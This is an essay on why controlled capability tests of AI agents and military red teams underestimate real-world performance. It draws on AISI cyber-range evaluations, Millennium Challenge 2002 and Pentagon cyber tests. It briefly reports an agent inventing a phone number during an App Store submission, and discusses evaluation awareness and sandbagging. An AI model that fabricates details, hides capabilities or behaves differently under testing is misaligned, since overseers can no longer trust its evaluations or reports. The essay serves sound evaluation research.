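# Why controlled tests underpredict what AI agents do in the real world

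## What a controlled capability test can and cannot show

A controlled capability test is a trial of what a system can do within limits that an assessor sets, such as how long the trial lasts, which tools the system gets, what it may attack, and what counts as success. Armies test their plans and weapons this way, and nuclear sites test their guards. AI developers and government institutes now run such tests on AI agents, usually before a release. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) notes that companies and governments base highly consequential release decisions partly on these tests, and that test conditions differ from real use to varying degrees. If the limits make an agent look weaker than it is, those decisions rest partly on an underestimate of its capabilities.

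An AI agent is a language model (a program trained to continue text) that acts in steps and uses tools such as a command line or a web browser. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that an agent makes plans, adapts when outcomes are uncertain and works with little or no human oversight.

### An agent on a practice network

In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, tested whether Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could take over a company's computer network without human help. AISI used a cyber range, a simulated network built for practising or testing attacks. This range, called "The Last Ones", takes 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete them.

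A language model alone only produces text, so an agent also needs a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. The model writes a command, the scaffold runs it on the range and returns the output, and the model writes the next command. The loop stops when the agent finishes or exhausts its token budget, the cap on the text it may read and write in one attempt. AISI set the cap at 100 million tokens (a token is a chunk of text, often a short word or part of a longer one). AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps. It did not complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which centres on operational technology, the computers that run industrial machinery.

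Testers choose the prompt, tools and budget for a capability test. Trying to bring out a model's best performance through these choices is called elicitation, and it can also include further training. The elicitation gap is the difference between the measured score and what the same model achieves with better elicitation.

Assessors often act as a red team, people or automated systems that play the adversary to find weaknesses. Rules of engagement limit a red team's targets, methods and time. Real attackers are not bound by these rules, which is one reason Bengio and colleagues warn that a red team's failure to find weaknesses does not show that the risk is low.

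### Why a success and a failure carry different weight

Mythos Preview's three completed runs on "The Last Ones" show that it can take over that network with that budget and scaffold. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, call such a result a lower bound, meaning the system can do at least this much. Even so, the result generalizes only modestly. An agent that answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions will probably answer about 60% of further questions from the same set, but real-world tasks don't come from that set.

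The failure on "Cooling Tower" shows much less about the model's abilities. AISI pointed out that the model got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the range, so the result is little evidence of its skill with industrial equipment, which the range was meant to test. In other tests, an agent may run out of tokens, refuse the task on ethical grounds, or receive instructions cut short by a bug in the scaffold. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) gives more everyday examples: a CAPTCHA, a limit on how often a program may call a website, and a button that does not respond. All of these count as failures in the score.

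*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) uses philosophers' distinction between competence, which is having a capability, and performance, which is showing it. On one account that it cites, a system has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". Success on a test is then fairly direct evidence of competence, but failure is evidence of a missing capability only to the extent that the tester can rule out other causes. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic studies of AI, argues that a claim about a model's capability that omits how the tester elicited it is really a claim about a testing configuration.

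AISI later received a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this checkpoint completed "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 attempts. The newer version may simply have been better, so the result doesn't prove that the April test underestimated the earlier one. It does show that a product's failure on a test may soon be out of date, even if the product's name hasn't changed.

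A perfect score also does not show how much more an agent could do, because the score stops at 100%. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) derives this limit formally from the axiom that an agent's output depends on its input only through what the agent perceives. A pass places the examinee above the examiner without showing how far above, and a pass from an examiner too coarse for the task looks the same as a pass from an adequate one.

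Barnett and Thiergart argue that no test can set an upper bound on a model's capabilities, at least with current methods, because there is no principled way to tell whether elicitation has drawn out the model's best performance. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, by contrast, defines a capability evaluation as a procedure that yields an upper bound for a particular model in a particular deployment. A red team stands in for the human adversaries the developer worries about, and if a more capable red team fails to elicit a dangerous capability, those adversaries would fail too. A hundred full-time contractors are probably more capable than all the lone-wolf terrorists who might misuse a model, but they are not more capable than the whole community of outside researchers who could improve a model once its parameters are public.

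The two positions overlap, since Barnett and Thiergart grant that the substitution could work in principle against human misuse. But they doubt that today's evaluators meet its condition, especially against states with large budgets and secret expertise. So for misuse, the main question is the factual one of whether the tester or the attacker puts more skill and effort into the model. When the worry is an agent acting on its own, there is no human attacker to compare the tester with, and the agent might use abilities that no tester managed to bring out.

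A model's failure tells us more when another model has passed the same test, because we then know the test can be solved. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results on "Zero Energy", a harder range with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while its successors GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run. Sol might still have succeeded with a better scaffold or a larger budget.

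### Ten failures, fifty attempts

Chance affects the result even if the tester gets everything else right. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same agent may succeed on a range in one attempt and fail in the next. Even if it fails ten times out of ten, its true success rate could be above zero.

Call the true rate *p*. The chance of one failure is 1 − *p*, and the chance of ten in a row is (1 − *p*)^10. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which ten straight failures would happen only 5% of the time:

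(1 − *p*)^10 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.259.

Ten failures in ten attempts are therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of up to about 26%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives the formula for small drug trials in which no patient suffers a side effect, and warns against concluding from such a trial that the treatment is harmless. The 26% is a one-sided limit; the upper limit of a two-sided 95% interval is about 31%.

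The usual textbook error bar is badly wrong when every attempt fails. It is the observed success rate *r* plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of *r*(1 − *r*)/*n*, where *n* is the number of attempts. With no successes, both *r* and the error bar are zero, so the tester reports a success rate of 0% with apparent certainty. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with known true rates and found that such intervals were generally too narrow in small samples. Even with 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true rate 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. After ten failures in ten attempts, either gives a two-sided 95% interval with an upper limit of about 28%.

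Further failed attempts lower the upper bound on the model's success rate, but slowly. At 95% confidence, it takes 59 straight failures to bring the bound below 5% and 299 to bring it below 1%. At 100 million tokens per attempt, 59 failures could use 5.9 billion tokens for one model on one network.

If an agent has a 5% chance of succeeding on each attempt, an attacker who runs it 50 times has about a 92% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95^50, assuming the attempts are independent). Yet in a ten-attempt test, the same agent would more often than not fail every time.

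| True success rate per attempt | Chance that all 10 test attempts fail | Chance of at least one success in 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 39% |
| 5% | 60% | 92% |
| 10% | 35% | 99.5% |
| 26% | 5% | almost 100% |

The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, meaning that each has the same chance of success and the result of one does not alter the chances of the next. Suppose instead that an agent averages 5% because it always breaks into one network in twenty and never into the other nineteen. Fifty attempts on a single network picked at random then have only a 5% chance of producing a success, because if the first attempt fails, the other 49 will too. An attacker who tries fifty different networks, and does not care which one is breached, again has a 92% chance of getting into at least one.

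Real attempts are not always independent. The odds of success can rise if the attacker studies each failure and repairs the scaffold, or fall if a defender notices the first attempt and closes the gap. If all ten failed attempts behind the 26% ceiling ran on one range, the ceiling applies only to that range. Statisticians call observations that share a cause in this way clustered, and Bowyer and colleagues found that in small samples even the standard correction for clustering left the intervals unreliable.

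### Three things a test may have to predict

Whether a test result was too low depends on what the assessor wanted it to predict. A firm that plans to hand its bookkeeping to an agent needs to know the agent's average success rate on ordinary work for ordinary users. A security agency needs to know the best result a determined user can get with money, patience and as many retries as it takes. Both questions concern what an agent can do when someone asks. What it does when nobody has asked is a question of propensity, which means what a system tends to do rather than what it is able to do.

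One experiment by Kapoor and colleagues illustrates all of these points. They told an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store, and it did so for about $1,000, with one avoidable manual intervention. The success shows that the task is possible, which makes it useful for measuring the best obtainable result. It is weak evidence of average performance because a single success is compatible with a low success rate, as Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge. The agent also invented a phone number for Apple's review process, which was discovered only because someone read the logs.

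Propensity is the hardest of the three to test. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a scenario that tempts an agent to misbehave can reveal misconduct but can never give robust evidence that there is none. The agent may also recognize or suspect that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) and act differently as a result. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. A model might even fail on purpose to hide a capability, which researchers call sandbagging, so propensity can also distort the measurement of capability.

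The same test result can overstate an agent's capability in one setting and understate it in another. The 3 successes in 10 on "The Last Ones" probably overstate an agent's chances against a typical well-defended company, because the range had no active defenders and the agent faced no penalty for setting off alarms. They probably understate what a well-funded attacker could achieve, since AISI expected performance to keep rising beyond the 100-million-token cap. They don't show whether an agent would take unrequested actions, because AISI explicitly directed the model to attack.

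### What could make a test read low

The candidate causes of underprediction are these:

- **Time and budget:** the attempt ends before the agent has finished.
- **Scaffold:** the agent lacks tools, memory or a working loop that a later user supplies.
- **Targets:** the artificial target lacks weaknesses or outside connections that real ones have.
- **Rules:** the test forbids, or does not count, moves that are open to a real adversary.
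- **Number of attempts:** the assessor tries a few times and the user tries many.
- **Evaluation awareness:** the model suspects a test and behaves differently.

Extra attempts, larger budgets and evaluation awareness can affect different predictions. Extra attempts don't change the average success rate, but they make at least one success more likely, which matters to someone who can use one success and discard forty-nine failures. A larger budget may raise both the average and the best result. An agent's awareness that it is being evaluated could distort anything a test measures, most obviously its propensity to act in certain ways.

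### The view that clean tests flatter agents

Many researchers expect controlled tests to overstate what agents can do in the real world. A task that a computer can grade must be precisely specified, and developers can train for a task specified that precisely. Questions also leak into training data, directly or in close paraphrase. Real work is messier than a test, with vague instructions and surroundings that no sandbox fully copies. Kapoor and colleagues regard such overstatement as a frequent fault of benchmarks (standard sets of automatically graded tasks), though they also list reasons why tests can understate what agents do.

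A stronger version of the objection is that failures are underreported. Somebody writes an incident report when an agent breaks into a real network, but usually nobody does when an agent tries the same thing and fails. A collection of cases in which agents did better than their tests predicted could therefore look impressive even if tests overstated agents' real-world performance nine times out of ten.

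Incidents also make poor experiments, because the target, the effort and often the model differ from those in the test. To measure how one limit affects a score, a tester has to run the same model on the same task twice and change only that limit.

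## Millennium Challenge 2002: a war game whose script bound the red team

In the summer of 2002, the US military fought a simulated war in the Persian Gulf. The red team sank much of the American fleet within minutes. The organizers returned most of the ships to play and restricted what the red team could do, and the American side then won. Gary Anderson and Dave Dilegge, who both worked on red teaming for the event, write in War on the Rocks' *Six Rules for Wargaming* that teachers of wargaming have used it ever since as an example of how not to run a war game.

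### What the exercise was meant to test

Congress ordered Millennium Challenge 2002. U.S. Joint Forces Command, which developed ways for the armed services to fight together, ran the exercise from 24 July to 15 August. According to the command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report*, more than 13,500 service members took part. The exercise took two years to prepare and cost $250 million. Most of the fighting happened in 42 linked computer models, while real troops, ships and aircraft manoeuvred at nine sites.

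The command wanted to test "rapid decisive operations", a plan for beating an enemy quickly by attacking its will and cohesion instead of wearing down its forces. Two other concepts supported the plan. In effects-based operations, commanders choose military, diplomatic and economic measures to produce a particular reaction in the enemy. Operational net assessment pools intelligence from many agencies to show commanders how the enemy works and what it may do next. According to *Millennium Challenge 2002* (Myers, 2002), the hypothesis was that a better joint headquarters using both concepts could conduct rapid decisive operations against a determined enemy in 2007.

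Lt. Gen. B. B. Bell led the 350 people on the American side, called Blue. Retired Marine Lt. Gen. Paul Van Riper led the 90 people playing the enemy, called Red, which was widely understood to stand for Iraq or Iran. A control group ruled on the result of each clash and could intervene. Zenko (2015) reports in *Millennium Challenge* that Gen. Buck Kernan, the head of Joint Forces Command, announced beforehand that "this is free play" and that Red could win.

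In free play, each side chooses its own moves and nobody fixes the outcome in advance, whereas a scripted game, as Slate explains, requires both sides to carry out certain attacks and responses. Van Riper had reason to insist on free play. In the command's war game the year before, the control group had told him that Blue had destroyed all 21 of his buried missiles. Blue had never found them, but the controllers assumed that future sensors would.

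### The opening attack

Blue began with an eight-point ultimatum that ended with a demand for surrender. Van Riper expected an invasion whatever he replied, so he struck first. His forces fired missiles from land, commercial ships and low-flying aircraft that kept radio silence, while speedboats packed with explosives headed for the fleet. Couriers carried the most sensitive orders and control towers signalled to aircraft with lights, which left Blue little to intercept. By Van Riper's account, the attack was over in five or ten minutes.

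Just Security puts Blue's losses at 16 ships: an aircraft carrier, ten cruisers and five amphibious ships, which carry landing troops. Zenko puts them at 19. Van Riper (2002), in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002*, writes that the control group officially counted only four ships as destroyed, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. He says the group worked backwards from the minimum number of ships Blue needed to carry on.

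The speedboats that feature in most retellings may have mattered little. In the same report, Van Riper judged that Red's small boats, fishing fleet and captured freighters had minimal effects. A column published by the U.S. Naval Institute in October 2002 also cast doubt on the boat attack, because hitting all the major ships at once would have taken considerable coordination.

### What each restriction spoiled

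From 29 July, the exercise director sent orders for Red directly to Van Riper's chief of staff. Van Riper gave up command and stayed on as an adviser. He wrote that from that day Blue no longer faced a thinking enemy, and that the organizers had decided the result by 31 July.

Joint Forces Command later conceded, in a passage of its 752-page report that Zenko quotes, that Red's free play was "constrained to the point where the end state was scripted", and that this guaranteed a Blue victory. The report became public only about a decade after the exercise. Jones, in *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes*, notes that it describes the loss of the carrier group as only "moderately unsuccessful".

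Some restrictions applied from the start, and others began after the attack on the fleet. The restrictions below come from Van Riper's report, except the ban on firing at transport aircraft, which Zenko describes.

| Restriction on Red | Organizers' reason | Conclusion it made unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| No major attacks between 9 p.m. and 9 a.m. | Too few staff to run the game around the clock | Blue's methods hold up under constant pressure |
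| Ballistic missiles only at set hours, with notice | The models depended on real-world systems | Blue can cope when the enemy picks the moment |
| No attacks on Blue's forces on their way to the Gulf | Blue could not revise its orders in time | Blue can deploy rapidly against resistance |
| No ambiguity about Red's political leadership for the first two days | Too few civilian officials were free to respond | Blue can combine diplomacy with force |
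| Air-defence radars on, and later any survivors off | The landings had to start on time | Blue can break through air defences |
| No fire at V-22 or C-130 transport aircraft | The landings had to go ahead | Troops can land by air on a defended coast |
| No chemical weapons | Out of character, too secret, and too slow to play out | Blue can handle an enemy with unconventional weapons |
| Surrender of two of four disputed islands | Blue could not gather enough force to take all four | Blue can concentrate its forces where they are needed |
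| Red commander's location scripted | Blue had failed to find him | Blue's intelligence can locate enemy leaders |

The order about air defences shows how a restriction could directly produce a favourable result. A radar gives away its position when it transmits, so a sensible defender uses it sparingly. On 29 July, the control group told Red's units to "illuminate and absorb expected BLUE strikes". If the strikes failed to clear the way, the control group would switch off the remaining defences itself. Yet Lt. Gen. William Hobbins, who led the air and space side of the experiment, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that stealth aircraft had been able to "kick down the door" of Red's air defences. The aircraft may deserve some of the credit, since the same order lists two types of anti-aircraft missile as already destroyed. But the result doesn't show how they would have fared against radars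 that stayed silent.

Operational net assessment received similar help. Bell's side praised the concept for identifying a terrorist group that special forces could attack without a large force. Van Riper said the information had come from special operations staff in the control group, who later "reverse-engineered" a link to the concept's database. When Blue began hunting for Red's commander, its sensors could not find him in the simulation. The control group then scripted his location each day until a planned raid killed him on 9 August.

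Blue also had weapons that it would probably not have had in 2007. It fired 67 more missile interceptors than would have existed even if the first 50 had arrived a year early. Van Riper judged that nobody should draw any conclusion from the success of Blue's missile defence. He considered some other irregularities less serious, rating the effect of biased news coverage in the game as minor and that of the confusing changes to the night rules as minimal.

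### Why the organizers intervened

Kernan and Maj. Gen. Dean Cash, who directed the experiment, answered the criticism at a Pentagon press conference that September. The transcript, *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002), shows that using live forces constrained the organizers. Congress had required live forces, and the C-17 transport planes were available for only 36 hours. If Red had contaminated a landing zone with chemical weapons, a real commander would have waited or landed somewhere else. The organizers could do neither, so they told Van Riper that he could not use the weapons yet.

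Returning the ships to play had a similar justification. Troops were waiting in North Carolina and California to rehearse landings, and they would have had nothing to do if the fleet had stayed sunk. Gen. Peter Pace, then vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that a force killed on the first day could either sit idle for the next 13 days or be revived for 13 more days of experiment. *IX. How MC 02 played out from USJFCOM's perspective* (2006), a blog post otherwise sympathetic to Van Riper, accepts that argument.

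That argument justifies refloating the ships, but it is a poor reason to use the later victories as evidence. Kernan said that Van Riper had judged the event as an exercise, in which troops practise existing methods, when it was an experiment to test a hypothesis. But an experiment needs the possibility of failure more than a training exercise does. The organizers could have recorded the first battle as a result and treated the landings as training. Anderson and Dilegge say that the control group restored Blue's forces several times, removing some of Red's capabilities each time, and promised that the analysis would account for the earlier defeats. They say that it did not, and that the people who had developed the concepts oversaw Blue, Red and the control group, so they could overrule an embarrassing result.

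The command acknowledged some failures. Cash admitted that operational net assessment had failed before the attack on the fleet. The controllers could see the strike coming, but Blue's staff could not. Myers reports that the command sent both that concept and effects-based operations back for more work, while recommending immediate investment in other concepts. He also concedes that US forces could not yet conduct rapid decisive operations on the desired scale. But Zenko reports that officials emphasized at press conferences that every major concept had been validated.

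### Flaws that helped the red team

Free play has its own weakness, because an unconstrained adversary can exploit faults in the simulation as well as in the enemy's plans. Kernan described two simulation faults that affected the attack on the fleet. The real amphibious ships had to stay in narrow training lanes near the coast, and the simulation moved Blue's simulated ships to match. That put the fleet within sight of the shore, whereas the Navy would normally have fought from over the horizon. Also, the software for the ships' self-defence systems was built for the open sea. It began firing at civilian traffic as soon as the organizers turned it on, so they switched it off.

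Van Riper's report mentions another fault, that Blue's missiles could not shoot down missiles launched from aircraft. A retired naval officer who had assessed the damage then removed every hit by an air-launched missile and found that Blue would have lost only one ship fewer, the cruiser *Antietam*. This is the nearest thing to a measurement of how far the simulation favoured Red, and the effect is small. However, he did not recount the losses with the fleet back over the horizon or its own defences back on, changes that might have saved many more ships. Not all the errors favoured Red. Van Riper complained that the models misrepresented some of his equipment, which left his anti-aircraft missiles too easy to destroy.

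The Japanese war games before the Battle of Midway in 1942 are the usual precedent for restoring sunk ships during a game. In the popular version, which the U.S. Naval Institute column repeats, the game foretold the loss of several Japanese carriers, and the umpires cancelled the sinkings to spare their superiors' pride. Two former Japanese naval officers, Mitsuo Fuchida and Masatake Okumiya, give a different account. They write that the umpire ruled that bombers based on Midway had scored nine hits and sunk two carriers. Rear Admiral Matome Ugaki cut this to three hits and one carrier, which then reappeared for the next operation. The historians Jonathan Parshall and Anthony Tully have since shown that Fuchida was unreliable on other parts of the battle. Even if the story is accurate, the game did not predict what happened. In the battle, bombers from Midway hit none of the four Japanese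 carriers, and dive-bombers from American carriers destroyed them all. Ugaki's lower figure was closer to the truth than the umpire's, although that does not justify bringing back the carrier he had agreed was sunk.

### What a scripted victory is worth

A result is evidence for a concept only if it is more likely when the concept works than when it doesn't. Suppose, for illustration, that Blue would win 80% of unrestricted games if its concepts worked and 30% if they didn't. A win would then be about 2.7 times as likely if the concepts worked, which is modest evidence in their favour. If the control group guarantees the win, its probability is 100% whether or not the concepts work, so the win is not evidence that they work. A milder restriction, such as the ban on night attacks, probably weakens the evidence without eliminating it.

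The scripted surrender of the two islands lost information in the same way. Van Riper saw three possible reasons why Blue could not gather enough force to take all four islands: the designers had made Red too strong, Blue's intelligence had failed to direct its attacks, or the models had left Red with troops that it should already have lost. Further play might have helped to tell these apart, but the organizers' order to surrender prevented that.

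Blue's failures are more informative than its victories because they happened despite the help it received. Van Riper noted that Red still held its southern mainland at the end, and that Blue had needed another 23 days to bring in enough forces and begin its offensive. This evidence is imperfect, since some constraints hurt Blue. Kernan said the organizers had pushed Bell into a risky raid before conditions were ready, because a proper build-up would have taken too long.

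None of this shows how much the script understated a real enemy. Comparing Red's success on the day of the attack with its later defeat doesn't isolate the script's effect, because Blue had learned from the first attack and defended itself better, and Red had lost its original commander as well as some of its options. No real adversary has fought the same battle, either. The National Security Archive's *Rigged War Game Exposed US Vulnerability to Low-Tech Warfare* (2024) repeats Jones's view that the findings foreshadowed the difficulties of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Unlike Red, Iraq did not sink an American carrier group with a surprise missile attack, so the resemblance is loose.

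Tests of AI agents rarely fix the outcome this completely. An agent with a small token budget can still pass or fail, so its score shows what it can do within that budget. The closer parallel is a rule that forbids a particular move. Millennium Challenge produced no evidence about how Blue would cope with a chemical attack on its troops, because Red never got to make one. Similarly, a test that forbids an agent to attack anything outside a practice network can't measure how well the agent could attack outside targets, even if the test is run perfectly.

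## Cyber tests of US weapon systems: red teams short of time and tools

A deadline is a less visible limit on a red team than the orders Van Riper was given, but it can hide as many problems. Between 2012 and 2017, US military testers tried to hack major weapon systems that were still in development, and they found flaws that could ruin a mission in nearly all of them. *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) summarizes these results for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO concluded that the Pentagon probably knew of only a fraction of the vulnerabilities, partly because of the limits on the tests.

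GAO's auditors read test reports and interviewed officials from nine programme offices, which each manage the development of a weapon. They chose the nine deliberately, so the interviews may not represent all programmes. They also withheld the weapons' names for security reasons, so outsiders cannot check individual cases.

### What the test teams achieved

A two-person team got into a weapon system within an hour and had full control of it within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. A third took over the operators' terminals and could watch their screens in real time. One team displayed a message on users' screens telling them to insert two quarters to continue.

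The testers used only nascent to moderate techniques on the Pentagon's four-tier scale of attackers, which runs from nascent through limited and moderate to advanced. Moderate attackers can use customized malicious software, while advanced ones can run long operations that combine several sources of intelligence. Some weapons ran commercial or open-source software with its default password, which the testers looked up online. In some cases, just scanning a system made parts of it shut down.

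Defenders often failed to detect the red teams. One team operated unnoticed for several weeks, and another went undetected even though it was deliberately "noisy". On one weapon, the intrusion alarm worked but was always red, so the operators had learned to ignore it. On another, testers rebooted the system to imitate an attack, and the operators assumed it had crashed on its own, as it often did.

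A Pentagon test official told GAO that the speed of these break-ins is a poor measure of security. It makes little difference to an attacker with months to spare whether a password takes hours or days to break.

### Why a short test finds the easiest way in

Most of the tests lasted between a few days and a few weeks. One team had only 41 hours because outside events cut its test short. Real attackers can take much longer. The hackers who stole 4.2 million personnel files from the US Office of Personnel Management were in its networks for at least 14 months.

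A team with a deadline looks for the easiest or most effective route, and once it is inside, it has little reason to look for others. Suppose a weapon has 20 flaws and a team has a 5% chance of finding each one each day. The team then has a 64% chance of finding at least one flaw on the first day (1 − 0.95^20). If it keeps looking, it will find an average of about 4.5 flaws in five days (20 × (1 − 0.95^5)) and about 19 in 60 working days.

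Real flaws vary in how hard they are to find, which makes a short test more misleading. If the team has a 0.1% chance of finding a flaw each day, it has a 94% chance of missing that flaw in a sixty-day test. The test report will therefore list mostly flaws that are easy to find. Fixing them keeps out weaker attackers but may do little against one with time to find the rest.

GAO reports that testers generally find more vulnerabilities in longer tests than in shorter ones, though it gives no figure for the difference. A deadline limits human testers much as a token budget limits an AI agent, because either may end the attempt while there are still ideas to try.

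Programme offices did not always fix even the easy flaws. One office had fixed only 1 of the 20 vulnerabilities found in an earlier assessment, and the next test team used the remaining ones to take control of the weapon. Officials blamed a contractor's error. Leaving flaws unfixed keeps the weapon exposed and also wastes the second test, because a team that can reuse an old route learns little about new ones.

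Some targets were off limits no matter how much time the testers had. One team had no permission to attack the contractor's corporate networks, which the weapon used. Another could not attack through classified networks, and a third worked in a laboratory and had to simulate the weapon's outside communications. The tests generally left out counterfeit parts and industrial control systems, the computers that run equipment such as a ship's engines.

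### The complaint that the tests were unrealistic

Many programme officials told GAO that their systems were secure, including some whose systems nobody had tested. They pointed to the security controls they had installed. Some officials whose systems had been tested objected that the testers had more information and access than a real attacker would. Others said that a test was unrealistic if the testers relied on the programme office to tell them where the problems were.

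Test organizations and the National Security Agency (NSA) rejected the complaint. They replied that real attackers do not have the testers' short deadlines and limited funds, and that the testers' extra information and access represented what a moderate or advanced attacker could gather with more time.

This reply works only if the help roughly equals what such an attacker could obtain, and GAO reports no measurement of that. The artificial conditions it describes pushed in both directions:

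| Condition | Effect on the testers | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Design details from the programme office | Helped | They saved time that an outsider would spend studying the system |
| Starting as an insider or a visitor | Helped | The team did not have to break through the outer defences |
| Weapon still in development | May have helped | The maker could fix some flaws before troops received it |
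| A few days or weeks of access | Hindered | Slow searches and patient attacks were impossible |
| Nascent to moderate techniques | Hindered | Advanced attackers have more to choose from |
| Some networks off limits | Hindered | The ban closed possible routes |
| Telling operators about attacks they had missed | Hindered | Operators could respond to attacks they would not have noticed |
| Simulated outside connections | Unclear | A simulation may lack both the weaknesses and the protections of the real thing |

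The officials' complaint is strongest where a break-in depended on the testers' starting position. One system kept out remote attackers but not insiders or "near-siders" (people with physical access but no authorization, such as someone touring a warship). That result exposes a real danger from disloyal staff and visitors, but no weakness against a hacker abroad. GAO does not say how many of the break-ins began from inside, so there is no way to calculate how many would have succeeded without inside access.

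The complaint does not weaken other findings. The testers' knowledge of a weapon's design does not explain why operators ignored an alarm or failed to notice a noisy intruder for the length of a test. An unchanged factory password is also a weakness whether or not someone points it out.

### Exercises that kept the damage out

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), the Pentagon office that oversees realistic weapons testing, also sends red teams into military exercises. Its annual reports describe a different restriction on what red teams may do after they get in. In its *Cybersecurity* chapter for fiscal 2014, DOT&E reported that exercise authorities tended to let red teams enter networks and copy information but not disrupt anything. Two years later, it wrote that these authorities "seldom allow fully representative cyber-attacks".

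The reason was similar to the one for refloating the fleet in Millennium Challenge. Troops had come to practise other things, and a network failure would have disrupted their training. DOT&E noted in fiscal 2017 that a five-day exercise is barely long enough to check a force's basic skills, even without a cyberattack. But an exercise in which the network never fails can't show whether troops could carry on without it. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program* chapter for fiscal 2021 warns that the practice gives troops and their leaders a "false sense of confidence".

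That year, DOT&E also compared its red teams with the advanced attackers that intelligence agencies described. The most frequent gaps included too little time on the network, limited tools, weak techniques and unrealistic rules of engagement. Red teams also lacked plans for a coherent campaign from start to finish. The comparison does not show which gaps affected results most.

The best evidence on time comes from red teams that stayed longer. In fiscal 2015, U.S. Pacific Command let one operate throughout the year. DOT&E reported that it helped find critical vulnerabilities that "might have otherwise gone undetected". This suggests that short tests miss vulnerabilities, but nobody gave the same team the same task under a short deadline for comparison. Long operations were also hard to staff. By fiscal 2021, DOT&E was funding them at six commands, but planners and operators were so scarce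 that it called the work more "part-time" than persistent.

### Eligible Receiver: public tools only

A successful attack can be more alarming when the attackers had limited tools. In June 1997, the Pentagon held Eligible Receiver, its first high-level exercise in defending against a cyberattack. According to the National Security Archive, an NSA red team played hostile forces from North Korea, Iran and Cuba. The team used only publicly available equipment and software. It entered the National Military Command Center on the first day and the Pentagon's entire network within four days, according to an SC Magazine report on a book by the journalist Fred Kaplan. Many systems had very simple passwords or none.

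Rich Marshall, who helped design the exercise, recalls in Security Magazine's *Four Days in June* that he had to reassure government lawyers and the attorney general beforehand. He promised that the exercise would not break any laws, bring down the internet or reveal "sources and methods", the agency's techniques for getting into networks. That last promise probably helps explain why the team did not use its secret tools.

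Since the team succeeded without those tools, the result suggested that a much less capable adversary than the NSA could do the same. If the team had failed, the Pentagon would have learned little about attackers with tools of their own. According to the same magazine, the exercise also uncovered foreign spies already in the networks, which was some evidence that real adversaries could get in too. Still, the National Security Archive cautions that the public knows very little about Eligible Receiver. The claim that the team penetrated the "entire" network rests on accounts by Kaplan and participants.

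### What has changed since

Some defences have improved. As early as fiscal 2014, red teams found that certain beginner and intermediate techniques worked less often than before. By fiscal 2021, they had difficulty disrupting missions where well-trained staff actively defended "zero trust" networks, which keep checking users instead of trusting everyone already inside.

A fixed deadline restricts red teams more as defences improve. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessments* chapter for fiscal 2018 records a growing number of cases in which a red team needed more time to reach its objectives. A two-week limit rarely changes whether the team gets in when most attacks succeed in a day, but if they take a month, the team will fail where a patient attacker would succeed. The fiscal 2019 chapter describes a widening gap between red teams and the hackers of hostile states. Three years later, DOT&E judged that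 the Pentagon's defences were still falling behind what those adversaries could do.

The office has since shrunk. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to cut its authorized civilian posts from 126 to 30 and end contractor support, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. He projected in his memo that this would save $300 million a year. DOT&E had 173 weapons on its oversight list that month and removed 90 after the order, according to a GAO study covered in Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Some had been cancelled or merged with other programmes, and the office decided it no longer needed to oversee others.

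The armed services' own test organizations can still test a weapon after it is removed from the list, but one fewer independent office checks whether the test was adequate. DOT&E continues its cyber assessments, but in fiscal 2025 it still had too little data to judge whether U.S. Cyber Command's main collection of systems for cyber operations could keep working under attack.

### How European banks make up for lost time

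Financial regulators in the European Union have designed their tests to correct for lost time. The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) describes how a red team should imitate the attackers most likely to target a particular bank. The framework is voluntary, but the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, makes similar tests compulsory for large banks and other important financial firms. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) contains the detailed rules.

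An outside intelligence firm spends about four weeks studying the bank and its likely attackers. A small control team inside the bank then chooses at least three attack scenarios. Each scenario has "flags", which are objectives in the computer systems behind the bank's most important services, and the red team tries to reach them. The test is kept secret from the bank's ordinary defenders, who would otherwise be unusually alert.

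The red team attacks live systems, with their real staff and connections, so it avoids the problem of testing a weapon in a laboratory. This is riskier, since a mistake could crash a payment service or expose customers' data. The control team can suspend a test that threatens serious harm.

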